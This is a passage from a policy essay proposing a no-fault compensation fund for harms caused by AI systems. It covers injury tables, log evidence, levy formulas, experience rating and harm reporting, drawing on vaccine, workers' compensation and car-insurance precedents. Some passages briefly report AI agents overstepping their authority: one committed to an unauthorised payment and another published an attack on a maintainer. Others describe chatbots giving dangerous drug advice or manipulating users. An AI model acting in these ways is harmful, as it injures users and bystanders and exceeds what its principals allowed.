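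| An AI system makes a false accusation | The statement, proof that it is false, and evidence that someone acted on it | The loss follows within six months of publication | Someone else had already published it; the employer or client had another reason |

The payment row is the easiest to justify, because the loss has a date and an amount and usually only a few possible explanations, but its wording affects who is covered. The Davos agent agreed to a payment but never made one. The man paid nearly 4,000 euros himself to attend after the organisers threatened to bar him. A row that covered only payments by the agent would exclude him, so the draft also includes commitments. The fund would then have to decide whether the 4,000 euros counted as a loss, since he got to attend in return.

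The self-harm row is much harder to justify. People often turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, so self-harm soon after a conversation is weak evidence that the conversation caused it. The draft therefore requires harmful content in the log as well as the right timing. That requirement would exclude someone whose chatbot gradually drew them away from family and friends without ever mentioning self-harm. The fund also shouldn't reject a claim just because the person had a history of depression, since people with that history may be the most affected by what a chatbot tells them.

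A person falsely accused by an AI system may never have used it. An employer who turns down an applicant after reading a false AI summary rarely tells the applicant why. A fund might do better to pay a small fixed sum for the publication of the accusation, and to require proof that the accusation caused the loss only when the loss is larger, such as a job.

### What interaction logs can prove

Most AI claims would depend on the interaction log, much as vaccine claims depend on medical records. Yao describes this log as a complete, timestamped record of what the user typed, what the system produced, the tools it used and its intermediate steps. Yao is writing about lawsuits, where a court could use the log to check whether a harmful step served the user's goal and was within the user's permissions, and whether the system asked for confirmation before doing something risky. A fund could use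 the same checks to decide whether a payment made by the system was unauthorised, without asking who was careless.

A log is much less useful as evidence of what happened away from the screen. It can prove that the pharmacy assistant told a patient to take ibuprofen, but not that he took it, or that he wouldn't have taken it anyway. A fund would need receipts, medical notes or the claimant's own statement for that.

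The claimant often doesn't have the log. In the pharmacy case, the chain might have the conversation, the software company might have the instructions it added to each question, and the developer might have the record of which model version answered. The maintainer in Yao's case had only the published attack. Yao expects the evidence in such a case to be spread across the operator's settings and prompts, draft posts, and the records of several platforms.

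Yao would require the firm that controls the logging to keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. If the records are missing, a court could assume that they would have counted against that firm. This works in a lawsuit because the firm may then have to pay damages. In a no-fault fund, the money comes from every contributor, so a firm that deleted its logs would lose almost nothing if the claim were accepted. The fund would need to charge that firm separately for the missing logs. It would also still need some proof that the claimant had used the service, or it would attract invented claims.

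The fund should also retrieve the log for the claimant. Estonia's vaccine scheme does something similar with health records. A claimant logs in to the national health portal and selects a button, and the scheme retrieves their vaccination and medical history. Gyurko and colleagues think this works well partly because Estonia already keeps nearly everything in one digital system. AI firms have no common system, so a fund would have to set a standard format and a deadline for handing over records.

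### The warfarin claim from filing to payment

A claim by the patient in the pharmacy example shows how the draft table would work. He files it through the pharmacy's app with his hospital discharge letter and a receipt for the ibuprofen. A caseworker checks that the fund covers the service and that he filed in time, then asks the pharmacy chain, the software company and the developer for their records.

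The log shows that he mentioned warfarin and that the assistant told him ibuprofen was fine. The ibuprofen label warns against the combination. The receipt is from the same evening, and the hospital recorded the bleed seven days later, within the 14-day window. He has met every condition in the row, so the fund presumes that the advice caused the bleed.

A doctor working for the fund then looks for another cause. The hospital's blood test shows a normal level of warfarin activity, and the patient has no history of ulcers. If the test had shown that he was taking far too much warfarin, the doctor might have concluded that he would have bled anyway. The doctor finds no other cause, so the presumption stands and the fund accepts the claim.

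Suppose the fund pays medical bills that insurance doesn't cover, two thirds of lost wages and a fixed $5,000 for pain. A claimant has $4,000 in uncovered bills and missed four weeks of work at $1,200 a week, so he gets $3,200 for wages and $12,200 in total. If the fund follows the vaccine programme, he has 90 days to reject the award and sue.

If he had bled on day 20, he would have had to prove the cause, and the fund would need to estimate how often such bleeds happen anyway. If 10 in every 10,000 warfarin patients bleed over a certain period without ibuprofen, and 25 in 10,000 bleed with it, then ibuprofen accounts for 15 of the 25 bleeds, or 60%, so any one of them is more likely than not due to the ibuprofen. In general, if a product multiplies the risk by R, its share of the injuries is roughly (R − 1) / R, which is more than half only when R is greater than 2.

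If 18 patients bled with ibuprofen instead of 25, the share of bleeds caused by the drug would fall to 8 in 18, or 44%. Without better evidence about individual patients, all 18 would lose their claims, including the eight whose bleeds ibuprofen caused. A presumption would pay all 18, although ten would have bled anyway. Taiwan's method would give all 18 a smaller amount.

### Harms that fit a table badly

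The same arithmetic applies to discrimination. Suppose an AI recruitment tool rejects 60% of the women who apply for a job and 50% of equally qualified men. That is strong evidence of discrimination if enough people applied. But about 50 of every 60 rejected women would have been rejected at the men's rate too, and nobody can tell which ten would not. Each woman has only about a one in six chance of being among the ten, so none could show that discrimination probably caused her rejection. Her log would contain her score but not the score a man with the same record would have received. An audit of all the applications can detect the discrimination much more easily than individual claims can, and a group payment would suit it better.

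Manipulation has no clear moment of injury. Someone whose chatbot slowly steers them towards an expensive product or a political view may never notice, and friends, the news and other websites influence them at the same time. A fund could list specific results that it covers, such as a purchase made after the system gave false information about the price. This would cover deception that leaves a dated record but exclude most manipulation.

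Job loss is different because the AI system may be working as its maker intended. An employer that replaces translators with a model may also have lost customers or wanted to cut costs anyway, so the cause is often unclear. Even when the cause is clear, the claim doesn't reveal a fault for a developer to fix. Unemployment insurance and retraining seem a much better way to help, because they don't require anyone to prove why a job disappeared.

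### How wide the table should be

If the table of presumed injuries is too broad, a fund will compensate many people whose conditions arose by coincidence. KFF reports that allies of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, have pressed to add as many as 300 conditions to the vaccine table, and that Kennedy wants the programme to cover autism. There is no credible evidence that vaccines cause autism, and the programme examined the question and dismissed the claims. Because autism is common, adding it could bankrupt the programme. An AI fund that presumed a chatbot had caused any depression in its regular users would face a similar risk.

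A wide table would also make the claims less useful to developers. If most people claiming for depression would have been depressed anyway, a fault that affected a few of them would be very hard to detect from the total number of claims.

A narrow table costs less but can hide new harms, because people are less likely to file a claim they expect to lose. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, nobody foresaw the link between the Pandemrix vaccine and narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, so a table drawn up before the vaccinations began would have left it out. Gyurko and colleagues point out that manufacturers had been making flu vaccines in much the same way for decades. AI developers have far less experience of how their products injure people, so the first table of AI harms would probably miss more.

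Claims already cover only a small part of the harm people suspect. The University of Oxford's *NFCS KPI Summary* (2024) found about 0.18 compensation claims per 1,000 COVID-19 vaccine doses in Finland, compared with about two reports of suspected side effects. Many of those reports would have been about minor reactions, so the gap doesn't mean that most people with a valid claim failed to file it. Still, a fund that discouraged claims outside its table would learn about even less of the suspected harm.

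The fund can reduce this problem by recording claims it doesn't pay. It could accept a claim for any harm, store the log and the description, and pay only if the claimant met the table's criteria or proved the cause some other way. Twenty unpaid claims about the same strange behaviour might then be enough to justify a new row in the table. In New Zealand, by contrast, a health professional has to submit the claim, and some people told Gyurko and colleagues that they couldn't find a doctor willing to do it, so their cases never reached the scheme.

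An AI fund would have to add rows to its table faster than the US vaccine program does. Changing the US vaccine table requires a review by an expert commission and 180 days of public comment, and the last major addition took about two years from proposal to final rule. Many AI models would be out of use by then. Describing harms by type, as the draft does, would at least mean the fund didn't have to revise the table for every new model.

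People injured before a change in coverage also need a way to claim or have an earlier claim reconsidered. Finland automatically reconsiders earlier claims when new evidence about a side effect appears. In the main US programme, people who become eligible through a change to the injury table have two years to claim, for injuries up to eight years old. An AI fund could adopt the same rule, but if a firm deleted its logs after 30 days, most of those claimants would have no evidence.

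## Setting the levy so that firms stay careful

The levy has to cover the warfarin patient's $12,200. If every contributing firm pays the same amount, none of them saves much by fixing the assistant that gave the bad advice. Charging the full amount to the firm behind the assistant would give that firm a strong reason to fix it. But the fund must first decide which firm that is, and the pharmacy chain, the software company and the developer will probably disagree.

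### Three ways to divide the bill

A flat levy charges each firm by its size, for example by how many users it has or how many cars it sells. An experience-rated levy also depends on the firm's record of claims. Alternatively, the fund can pay the victim and then recover the money from the firm responsible, as the US oil spill fund does.

One formula covers the first two:

levy = (1 − w) × the firm's share of average cost + w × its own claims cost

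The firm's share of average cost is what it would pay if the fund split the total bill among firms by size. The weight w runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the firm pays only this share, and at 1 it pays for exactly the claims it causes.

Suppose an industry has two firms of equal size. The first causes $40 million of claims a year and the second $10 million, so the fund needs $50 million. A flat levy charges each firm $25 million. With w = 0.5, the first firm pays half of $25 million plus half of $40 million, which is $32.5 million, and the second pays $17.5 million.

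Now suppose the first firm could spend $8 million a year on a safety measure that cuts its claims by $12 million. The measure is worth having, but under the flat levy the fund's bill would fall to $38 million and each firm's levy to $19 million, so the first firm would spend $8 million to save $6 million. With w = 0.5, its levy would fall by $9 million to $23.5 million, which more than covers the cost of the measure.

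| | w = 0 (flat) | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm's levy before the measure | $25m | $32.5m | $40m |
| Second firm's levy before the measure | $25m | $17.5m | $10m |
| First firm's saving from the measure | $6m | $9m | $12m |
| Second firm's saving from the measure | $6m | $3m | $0 |
| Is it worth $8m to the first firm? | No | Yes | Yes |

Under the flat levy, half the benefit goes to a competitor that did nothing.

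An example with only two firms makes the flat levy look better than it is, because each firm still pays for half of its own claims. If a firm makes up a share s of the industry, each dollar of claims it prevents saves it w + (1 − w) × s dollars. With ten equal firms, s is 0.1. The same safety measure would then save the first firm only $1.2 million under a flat levy and $6.6 million at w = 0.5, both less than the $8 million it costs. For the firm to break even, w would have to be about 0.63.

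A fund that pays first and recovers the money later can give firms much the same incentive. If it recovers 60% of what it pays from the firms responsible and spreads the rest by size, the average firm is in the same position as with w = 0.6. If the fund can recover only from careless firms, it must prove fault in each case, though it would have more staff and expertise for this than an injured patient has. If it can recover whenever a firm's product caused the harm, it doesn't have to prove fault, but it still can't collect from a bankrupt firm.

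### Why not charge firms for all of their own claims

A higher weight gives firms a better reason to be careful, but one reason to set w below 1 is that a small firm's claims depend heavily on luck. Suppose an assistant seriously injures one user in 100,000 each year, and a start-up has 50,000 users. The start-up should expect one claim every two years on average, and in about 61% of years it will have none. Its record over a year or two is almost no evidence of how safe its product is, but a single large claim could ruin it if w were 1.

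Actuaries deal with this by increasing the weight with the size of the firm. A common formula is w = n / (n + k), where n is the firm's expected number of claims and k is a constant that reflects how much claims vary by chance. If k is 100, a firm that expects ten claims a year gets a weight of 0.09 and one that expects 400 gets 0.8. Workers' compensation in the United States follows the same principle and generally excludes the smallest employers from experience rating. For AI, this would put most of the pressure on the largest developers and deployers, whose failures also reach the most people. Small firms would have hardly any reason to reduce their claims.

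Experience rating also works slowly. American insurers typically base an employer's workers' compensation premium on about three years of claims, excluding the most recent year. A factory may use the same press throughout that period, but an AI developer would be paying for models it had already withdrawn. A firm that released a carelessly built model this year might sell the business before its levy rose. A fund could shorten the delay by making the firm pay part of each award directly. If the firm had to pay the first $5,000 of the warfarin award, its managers would hear about the case within weeks.

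The formula also assumes that each claim belongs to one firm. The fund could charge the pharmacy chain, which the patient can name, and leave the chain to recover money from its suppliers by contract. A pharmacy chain may manage this, but a small clinic has little bargaining power against a large AI developer. The fund could instead fix the shares in advance, with perhaps half of each claim going to the developer's record. That is simple, but it weakens the developer's incentive to prevent harm. With w = 0.5 and half of each claim on its record, a large developer that prevents a claim sees its levy fall by only about a quarter of the claim's cost, plus its small share of the general saving.

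A firm that pays more for each claim also has more reason to discourage people from claiming. Its levy therefore cannot safely depend heavily on its own claims unless someone outside the firm can find out about injuries.

### Charging for precautions

A fund can distinguish between firms before any claims arrive. Insurers inspect factories, require sprinklers and refuse to cover businesses that won't install them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when such efforts reduce harm by more than the insurance itself increases it. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, lists the methods insurers use: pricing each customer's risk, leaving part of the loss with the customer, monitoring behaviour, setting safety conditions and refusing claims from customers who broke those conditions. A compensation fund could use nearly all of these. It should not refuse victims'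 claims because a firm broke the conditions, since victims had no say in the firm's precautions, but it could bill the firm.

Setting the levy by risk matters most for a firm that cannot pay for the harm it might do. Suppose the start-up with $30 million in assets has a product with a 1% chance each year of doing $300 million of harm. Without a fund, the start-up's expected annual loss is 1% of its assets, or $300,000, so a measure that halves the risk is worth only $150,000 a year to it. If a fund charges the full expected cost of $3 million a year, the same measure saves the start-up $1.5 million, ten times as much, provided the fund can tell whether the start-up has taken the measure.

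That condition is hard to meet. Trout also reports the case against relying on insurers. Some have set prices too low to win customers, and some have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information that could be used against them. A public fund with compulsory membership doesn't compete for customers, so it avoids the first problem. But it could easily repeat the second by giving discounts for certificates and policies that have little connection with whether the assistant handles warfarin correctly.

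Trout argues that insurance can do less to improve safety for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's own customers, because customers can already take their business elsewhere. This is reasonable where customers can see the danger, but the warfarin patient probably could not, and the maintainer whom an AI agent attacked in print was not a customer. When setting a firm's levy, a fund might therefore give more weight to past injuries to bystanders than to customers.

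### Choosing the unit

A flat levy needs a unit to count, and AI services have no obvious equivalent of a car or a vaccine dose. A charge on revenue would miss services that are free to use. A charge per request would be the same for a birthday poem as for advice on blood thinners. A charge per user would be simple but would not reflect how heavily people use the product.

The unit on which the levy is charged matters even when w = 0, because it affects how much of an activity firms undertake. A company that pays a few cents for each action its agents take has some reason to avoid unnecessary actions, but no extra reason to make each action safer. Economists distinguish the level of activity from the level of care, and a flat levy per unit helps only with the first.

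Setting different rates for different uses would bring the levy closer to the risk. Firms might pay more per user for an AI medical assistant than for a spelling checker. Workers' compensation insurers set rates by occupation, charging more for roofers than for clerks, but employers can exploit this by listing workers in safer job categories than they belong in. Makowsky and Bacon (2023) used US accident investigations to identify workers who faced deadly risks in tasks outside their stated duties. When states raised mandatory benefits, and with them the cost of insurance, workers' extra pay for the risks of these tasks rose. Makowsky and Bacon take this as evidence that firms widely evade insurance costs by misclassifying workers.

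An AI firm could misdescribe its service more easily than an employer can misdescribe its workers' jobs. It could register a companion chatbot as a writing tool without changing the product. The fund would do better to classify a service by how people use it, perhaps by sampling its conversations, though sampling would raise privacy problems that a list of job titles does not.

### The vaccine fund's money

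The US vaccine programme has the purest flat levy of any large scheme. Every manufacturer, whatever its safety record, pays a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against, so a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed at $2.25.

The trust fund began fiscal 2025, on 1 October 2024, with $4.61 billion in US government securities, according to an official investment report, *Vaccine Injury Trust Fund* (2024). Over the previous twelve months, it received $241.8 million from the tax and $155.6 million in interest, so interest supplied about 39% of the total. OpenOMB's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Trust Fund* lists about $272 million set aside for claims in fiscal 2026. Tax revenue at its 2024 level would not quite cover that amount, but tax and interest together easily would. The balance alone would last about 17 years at that rate.

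The US vaccine injury programme shows that a small flat tax can finance a compensation scheme for decades when injuries are rare and sales are large and steady. But a manufacturer that made a vaccine safer would still pay the same rate, because Congress sets it by disease rather than by claims. The programme can work without that incentive because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must license each vaccine before anyone can sell it. Most AI products reach the public without any such approval, so an AI fund that copied the tax would lack this safeguard.

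A reserve of this size also took years to build. A new AI fund would start with nothing and might face its largest claims first, which is a reason to let it borrow and to review the levy rate every year or two.

### Pearl's levy recalculated

Pearl estimated the tax for driverless cars from three figures: about 35,000 fatal crashes a year in the United States at $1.4 million each, about 2.4 million injuries at roughly $7,000 each, and a predicted 94% cut in crashes from full automation. Pearl stresses that the calculation is rough, but it also mistakenly halves the fatal crashes and injuries that would remain. A 94% cut would leave 2,100 fatal crashes (6% of 35,000) and 144,000 injuries (6% of 2.4 million), while the article gives 1,050 and 72,000.

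| | In the article | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes a year | 1,050 | 2,100 |
| Injuries a year | 72,000 | 144,000 |
| Annual payments | About $2 billion | About $3.95 billion |
| Tax per car if 7.4 million sell each year | $270 | $534 |
| Tax per car if 2.5 million sell each year | $800 | $1,579 |

The corrected tax is still small compared with the price of a car, but the last figure exceeds the $1,500 that Pearl gave as a pessimistic upper limit.

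Other assumptions matter more than the slip. The $7,000 is an average for the 97% of injuries that are mild or moderate, and Pearl leaves out the serious 3%, which is 4,320 of the 144,000 injuries. If those cost $300,000 each, an illustrative figure, they would add about $1.3 billion a year.

A larger error runs in the other direction. Pearl applies the 94% cut to all US crashes, as if every car were driverless, but divides the cost among only one year's sales. At 2.5 million driverless cars sold a year, most cars would still have drivers, and the fund would not pay for their crashes. A better method is to estimate what one car will cost the fund over its life. Spread over roughly 280 million registered vehicles, $3.95 billion comes to about $14 per car each year, or about $210 over 15 years. On these assumptions, Pearl's original tax was, if anything, too high.

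Pearl's weakest figure is the 94% cut in crashes. Pearl reasons that automation removes human error, but the software will make errors of its own. If the cut were 80%, a fifth of crashes would remain instead of 6%, and the bill would more than triple. A small change in the estimated cut can therefore outweigh everything else in the calculation. Pearl could start from national statistics on deaths and injuries, but nobody has comparable figures for bad medical advice from chatbots, so an AI fund would have to set its first levy largely by judgement and correct it as claims came in.

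### What workers' compensation did to safety

For about a century, employers have paid premiums for no-fault injury insurance that depend on their past claims, which makes workers' compensation the closest precedent for an AI levy. In *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, Viscusi and Moore (1989) combined a 1982 survey of American households with federal records of deaths at work to estimate how death rates and wages varied with insurance benefits. They concluded that without workers' compensation, deaths on the job would rise by over 20%. More generous benefits could make workers less careful, but the higher premiums seemed to make employers careful enough to offset this.

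Deaths are a good measure here because employers can hide them less easily than injuries such as sprained backs. It also helps to compare places at about the same time. Econlib's *Job Safety* reports that US death rates at work fell from 37 per 100,000 workers in 1933 to 18 in 1970 as incomes rose, so comparing early and late years would credit insurance with much improvement it didn't cause. The weak point is how far the estimate extrapolates. Every state had workers' compensation by 1982, so Viscusi and Moore had to infer what would happen with no benefits from differences between more and less generous ones.

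Economic historians have found that fatal accidents in American coal mining seem to have risen after states introduced workers' compensation, while manufacturing had a better record. A likely explanation is that miners worked in scattered underground rooms where no supervisor could watch them. The employer paid for accidents that it could not cheaply prevent, while the miners, who could prevent some of them, were now better insured.

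For AI, this suggests charging whoever can fix what fails. A developer can retrain a model, and a pharmacy that uses it can pass drug questions to a pharmacist. A developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, is more like the mine owner because it cannot see or control what others do with them. Charging it for every injury would raise its costs without necessarily making the altered versions safer, so the deployer would often be the better firm to charge.

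Another part of the result applies only to some victims. Viscusi and Moore found that the insurance costs employers less than the premiums they pay, and other research suggests this is because workers accept lower wages in return for the cover. Users of an AI service might likewise pay a little more for one that belongs to a fund. Someone whom an AI system falsely accuses makes no such bargain with the developer, so only the levy and the law make the developer take account of that harm.

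### Benefits and time off work

Insurance can also affect what people do after an injury. The best-known study, by Bruce Meyer, Kip Viscusi and David Durbin in 1995, looked at what happened when Kentucky and Michigan raised the maximum weekly payment under workers' compensation. Benefits rose by about half for high earners. Lower earners served as a comparison group, because their payments were already below the old maximum and didn't change. High earners stayed off work for longer, while lower earners' absences hardly changed. A 10% rise in benefits led to about 3% or 4% more time off. Alan Krueger found a considerably stronger response to a smaller benefit increase in Minnesota in 1986.

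In the warfarin example, the fund replaces two thirds of lost wages. Replacing all of them would raise the weekly benefit by 50%, and on the Kentucky and Michigan estimates a four-week absence would become about 4.7 weeks. The total wage payment would rise from $3,200 to about $5,600, mostly because the patient gets more for each week and partly because he stays off work longer. The extra time off isn't necessarily wasted, since four weeks may have been too soon for a man with a recent bleeding ulcer to return to work.

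These findings should carry over to AI funds quite directly, because they concern injured people and not the firms that caused the injuries. But they apply only to payments that depend on how long the claimant is ill. They don't apply, for example, to the owner of an agent that overspends by $31, who gets $31 back however long he waits.

Medical payments can be a greater risk to a fund's finances. American no-fault car insurance, under which injured people claim first from their own insurer, was supposed to be cheaper than lawsuits. A study by the research group RAND found that injury costs in no-fault states were 12% higher than in other states in 1987 and 73% higher in 2004, mainly because of medical claims (Insurance Journal, 2010). *How Does Tort Law Affect Consumer Auto Insurance Costs?* (2015) found that household spending on car insurance fell by 12% in states that repealed no-fault.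 If an AI fund paid whatever hospitals charged, its levy could rise even while AI systems were getting safer, and firms would be right to complain that their safety measures were not bringing it down.

### Did no-fault car insurance make drivers careless?

Whether people take less care when they are less likely to be sued is the most studied question about moral hazard in no-fault schemes, and researchers still disagree about it. In the early and mid-1970s, sixteen US states adopted no-fault car insurance, which restricted lawsuits between drivers unless the injuries were more serious. If the threat of a lawsuit makes people drive carefully, traffic deaths should have risen in those states compared with the others.

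Elisabeth Landes reported in 1982 that no-fault car insurance laws had increased fatal accidents by between 2% and 15%, with the largest increases where the limits on suing were tightest. Cohen and Dehejia (2003) recount in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* that Zador and Lund reran her analysis with more years of data and found the opposite, and that two other studies found no significant effect. David Loughran, an economist at RAND, examined the years 1967 to 1989 and also found no evidence that no-fault had increased fatal accidents. He found no link with overall accident rates or driver negligence either.

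By contrast, Cummins, Phillips and Weiss estimated in *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance* that fatality rates were between 5.5% and 9.9% higher under no-fault than they would be under tort law, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine. They studied all US states from 1982 to 1994 and allowed for the possibility that states with certain accident patterns were more likely to choose no-fault.

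Cohen and Dehejia noticed that most states that restricted lawsuits made insurance compulsory at the same time, so the changes in deaths found in earlier work could have come from either. They used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998 and compared no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but still allowed lawsuits. No-fault was associated with about 6% more deaths. They translate this into 2,400 to 3,200 additional deaths a year, but that figure seems to apply the 6% to the whole country, although no more than 16 states had no-fault at any time.

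Their result is less certain than it first appears. When they looked only at the four-year window around each change in the law, which reduces the influence of slow trends in each state, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They attribute the loss of significance to the smaller sample, and they may be right. But the estimate also shrank, as one would expect if slow trends explained part of the original 6%.

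An effect on deaths would also be surprising, because every no-fault state let people sue once an injury passed a threshold, and a death would normally pass it. No-fault mainly removed lawsuits over lesser injuries, so it could increase deaths only by making people less careful in general. Loughran looked for that effect and didn't find it. A modest increase in deaths seems possible but is far from established, and Landes's upper figure looks too high.

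Cohen and Dehejia also found, more relevantly for a fund, that insurance alone seemed to increase traffic deaths. Making it compulsory cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%, and each percentage-point drop was associated with about 2% more deaths. The drivers who became insured were those who had preferred to go without. *On the Road Again*, which covers US states from 1982 to 2006, also links more insurance to more deaths. A 1% increase in a state's required minimum cover was associated with about 0.1% more traffic deaths.

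An AI start-up that cannot pay for the harm it might do resembles these uninsured drivers. If a fund takes over its liability in exchange for a small flat levy, the start-up no longer risks losing even its own assets, and the driving evidence suggests that it might take more risks. A levy that reflects the start-up's risk could lead it to take fewer, as in the calculation above.

In other respects, drivers are a poor guide to AI firms. A careless driver may die in the crash, which keeps most people fairly careful whatever the law says, but an AI developer's staff don't share the injury when its model gives a user bad advice. Firms are also more likely than drivers to calculate what a precaution would save them. Both differences suggest that a fund that weakens financial incentives would affect AI firms more than no-fault affected drivers. Customers, regulators and the press could offset some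 of this effect, because they watch large AI developers much more closely than they watch any single driver.

### Where people cannot sue at all

New Zealand went further than any American state. Since 1974 its national scheme has covered almost all accidental injuries, and in return injured people cannot sue for compensation. Drivers pay their share mainly through vehicle licence fees and a charge on petrol, which hardly depend on the individual driver's record. So w in the formula is close to 0, and there are almost no lawsuits to make up for it.

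Cohen and Dehejia cite a 1989 study by McEwin that found more road deaths under the no-fault laws of Australia and New Zealand, and a 1992 study by Devlin that found the same in Quebec. Quebec abolished lawsuits over road injuries in 1978 and at first charged drivers a flat premium for injury cover. The best reading of the evidence is probably that the danger lies in combining a flat charge with no right to sue, but the evidence comes from a few places in the 1970s, when seat-belt laws and petrol prices were changing too. New Zealand also kept criminal penalties for dangerous driving, and AI has few equivalents of traffic police.

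American vaccine manufacturers have come closest to the position an AI developer would be in under a fund that barred lawsuits. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the parents of a girl who had seizures after a DPT vaccination argued that the manufacturer should have sold a safer design. The Supreme Court ruled six to two that the 1986 vaccine law bars all such claims. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that Congress had left it to regulators and federal research programmes to improve vaccines. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that nobody would now make manufacturers keep their designs up to date with the science.

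The effect on safety is very hard to measure. The ruling applied to every manufacturer in every state on the same day, so there is no comparison group like the low earners in Kentucky. It also changed less than it appears to, because manufacturers had been largely free of such suits since the late 1980s.

The pertussis vaccine in the case suggests that lawsuits were not a reliable remedy either. Japan switched to a purified version with fewer side effects in 1981. The FDA did not license the newer type for infants until 1996, despite American lawsuits over the older one. Liability gave manufacturers a reason to want a safer product, but they still needed trials and a licence.

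An AI developer can often change a model or its instructions in days and needs nobody's permission. Financial incentives are therefore more useful for AI than for vaccines, because a firm that wants to fix a fault can act quickly. Losing those incentives is also more serious for AI, because no regulator has to approve a change that makes a model worse.

### Who joins a voluntary fund

Erdélyi and Erdélyi worry that the least reliable firms would be the keenest to join a voluntary scheme. Insurers call this adverse selection, where the customers who most want insurance are the ones who expect to claim.

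Suppose four equal-sized firms would cause claims of $5 million, $10 million, $20 million and $45 million a year. Outside the fund, each would pay its own claims plus legal costs of half that amount, for totals of $7.5 million, $15 million, $30 million and $67.5 million. A flat levy covering all four would be $20 million each, so the first two would leave. The levy for the other two would then rise to $32.5 million, and the third would leave as well. The only remaining member would be the most dangerous firm in the industry, so the fund would no longer pool claims across firms.

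Experience rating slows this down. With w = 0.5, the first firm still leaves and then the second, but the third stays because its levy is $26.25 million and it would pay $30 million outside. To keep all four, w would have to be at least 0.84. A high w therefore stops careful firms from paying for careless ones, as well as making safety measures worth buying. But it also gives members less protection from bad luck, and many of them would be joining for that protection.

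The example favors voluntary funds because it assumes that everyone with a valid claim would otherwise sue. Many injured people never do, and a fund that requires no proof of fault would attract claims that would never have reached court. Membership could then cost a firm far more than its lawsuits, even if the levy matched its record perfectly. This seems especially likely for AI injuries, which are so hard to sue over.

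Firms with few assets would have a different reason to stay out of a voluntary fund. A start-up with $30 million in assets can lose no more than that in court, so a levy based on $300 million of possible harm looks like a bad deal. The fund could therefore lose both the most careful firms and the firms whose victims most need it.

Victims also have a choice if they can reject the fund's offer and sue, as in Pearl's plan. Those with strong evidence of carelessness would tend to sue, while those with weak evidence would take the money. A patient whose lawyer found an internal message about the pharmacy assistant's failed drug-interaction tests would probably not settle for $12,200. The manufacturer or developer would then pay the levy and still face the most expensive lawsuits, which makes membership even less attractive.

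Compulsory membership for firms removes most of these problems, but it requires defining who must belong. A developer that gives its model away has no sales to tax, and one based abroad may ignore the bill. Charging the deployer would cover both cases, because a pharmacy that puts a free or foreign model in its app still has customers and premises in the patient's country.

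## Getting harms reported

A levy that depends on the claims made against a firm works only if injured people file them, and it gives the pharmacy chain a reason to hope that the warfarin patient never hears of the fund. The developer has the same reason if its engineers noticed the fault in their own tests and told nobody.

### Who could report a harm

The patient has the best reason to report, because the fund will pay him. He knows what the assistant told him and that he ended up in hospital, but he may not connect the two. The pharmacy chain hears complaints, but only from its own customers, and it may fear being blamed. The developer can compare failures across every business that uses its model and is usually the only one able to find the cause, but it also has the most to lose.

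*Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) describes American rules that require both medical device manufacturers and facilities such as hospitals to report deaths, injuries and serious malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration, which publishes the reports. A manufacturer thinking of hiding a malfunction has to consider that the hospital may report it anyway. An AI fund could similarly require both developers and deployers to report harms.

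### When hiding a harm pays

Suppose a developer discovers that its model has been giving dangerous advice about blood thinners, and nobody outside the company has noticed. Reporting this would cost $2 million in investigation, legal fees and lost customers. If the developer keeps quiet and someone finds out, it will pay $5 million instead. A firm that cares only about money will report if

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for hiding

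If the chance of discovery is 10%, hiding the harm costs the firm $0.5 million on average, so the firm hides it. The average cost rises to $3 million when the chance is 60%, so the firm reports the harm. The firm switches from hiding to reporting at a 40% chance of discovery.

A fund raises the chance of discovery by paying victims to come forward. Suppose the advice injured 18 people. If each has a one in 170 chance of suing, the chance that at least one sues is about 10%. If each instead has a one in 20 chance of claiming on a fund, the chance of at least one claim is about 60%. The formula is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁸, where q is each victim's chance of coming forward. This assumes, optimistically, that a single claim exposes the fault. If the advice had injured only two people, the chance of a claim would fall to about 10%.

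Experience rating discourages reporting by making it more expensive. Suppose a report would prompt victims to file $4 million in claims they would never otherwise have filed. Under a flat levy, other firms pay nearly all of that. If half the levy depends on a firm's own claims (w = 0.5 in the levy formula), the developer's bill rises by about $2 million. Reporting then costs the developer $4 million in total, so it keeps quiet even at a 60% chance of discovery. At w = 1, reporting costs $6 million, more than the whole penalty.

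So charging firms for their claims rewards them for keeping harms unreported as well as for preventing them. The figures slightly overstate the problem, because they are based on the assumption that the fund never adds hidden claims to the firm's record when it finds them.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, propose charging people who report their own harmful acts slightly less than they could expect to pay by keeping quiet. In the example with a 60% chance of discovery, the charge would be just under $3 million. The developer would still have almost as much reason to prevent the harm, because it can expect to pay about $3 million whether or not it reports. Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains: the authority doesn't have to spend money detecting those who report, and those who report pay a known sum instead of risking a larger one.

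The model also implies that an authority that rarely detects anything has to be lenient. At a 10% chance of discovery, the charge for reporting would have to be below $0.5 million. An AI fund couldn't lower the charge that far in this example, since most of the $2 million is costs the fund doesn't control, such as lost customers. The fund does control the levy, but an experience-rated levy makes reporting more expensive when it may need to be cheaper.

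A report may also help competitors. *Why companies don't share AV crash data* (Kelley, 2025) describes Cornell researchers' interviews with 12 people who work on safety at autonomous vehicle companies. Crash data can reveal how a company builds its machine-learning systems, and the interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The sample is small, but AI developers have much the same reason to be secretive. The Cornell team suggests sharing an account of each accident without the raw video. An AI developer could similarly describe a failure and the kind of question that triggers it without sharing the model or its training data.

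### Missing claims in workers' compensation

Employers in many places face this conflict too, because their workers' compensation premiums are experience-rated, meaning they depend on the firm's past claims. Claims suppression means discouraging or hiding valid claims to keep a firm's recorded claims low. It is only one reason claims go unreported, and probably not the main one.

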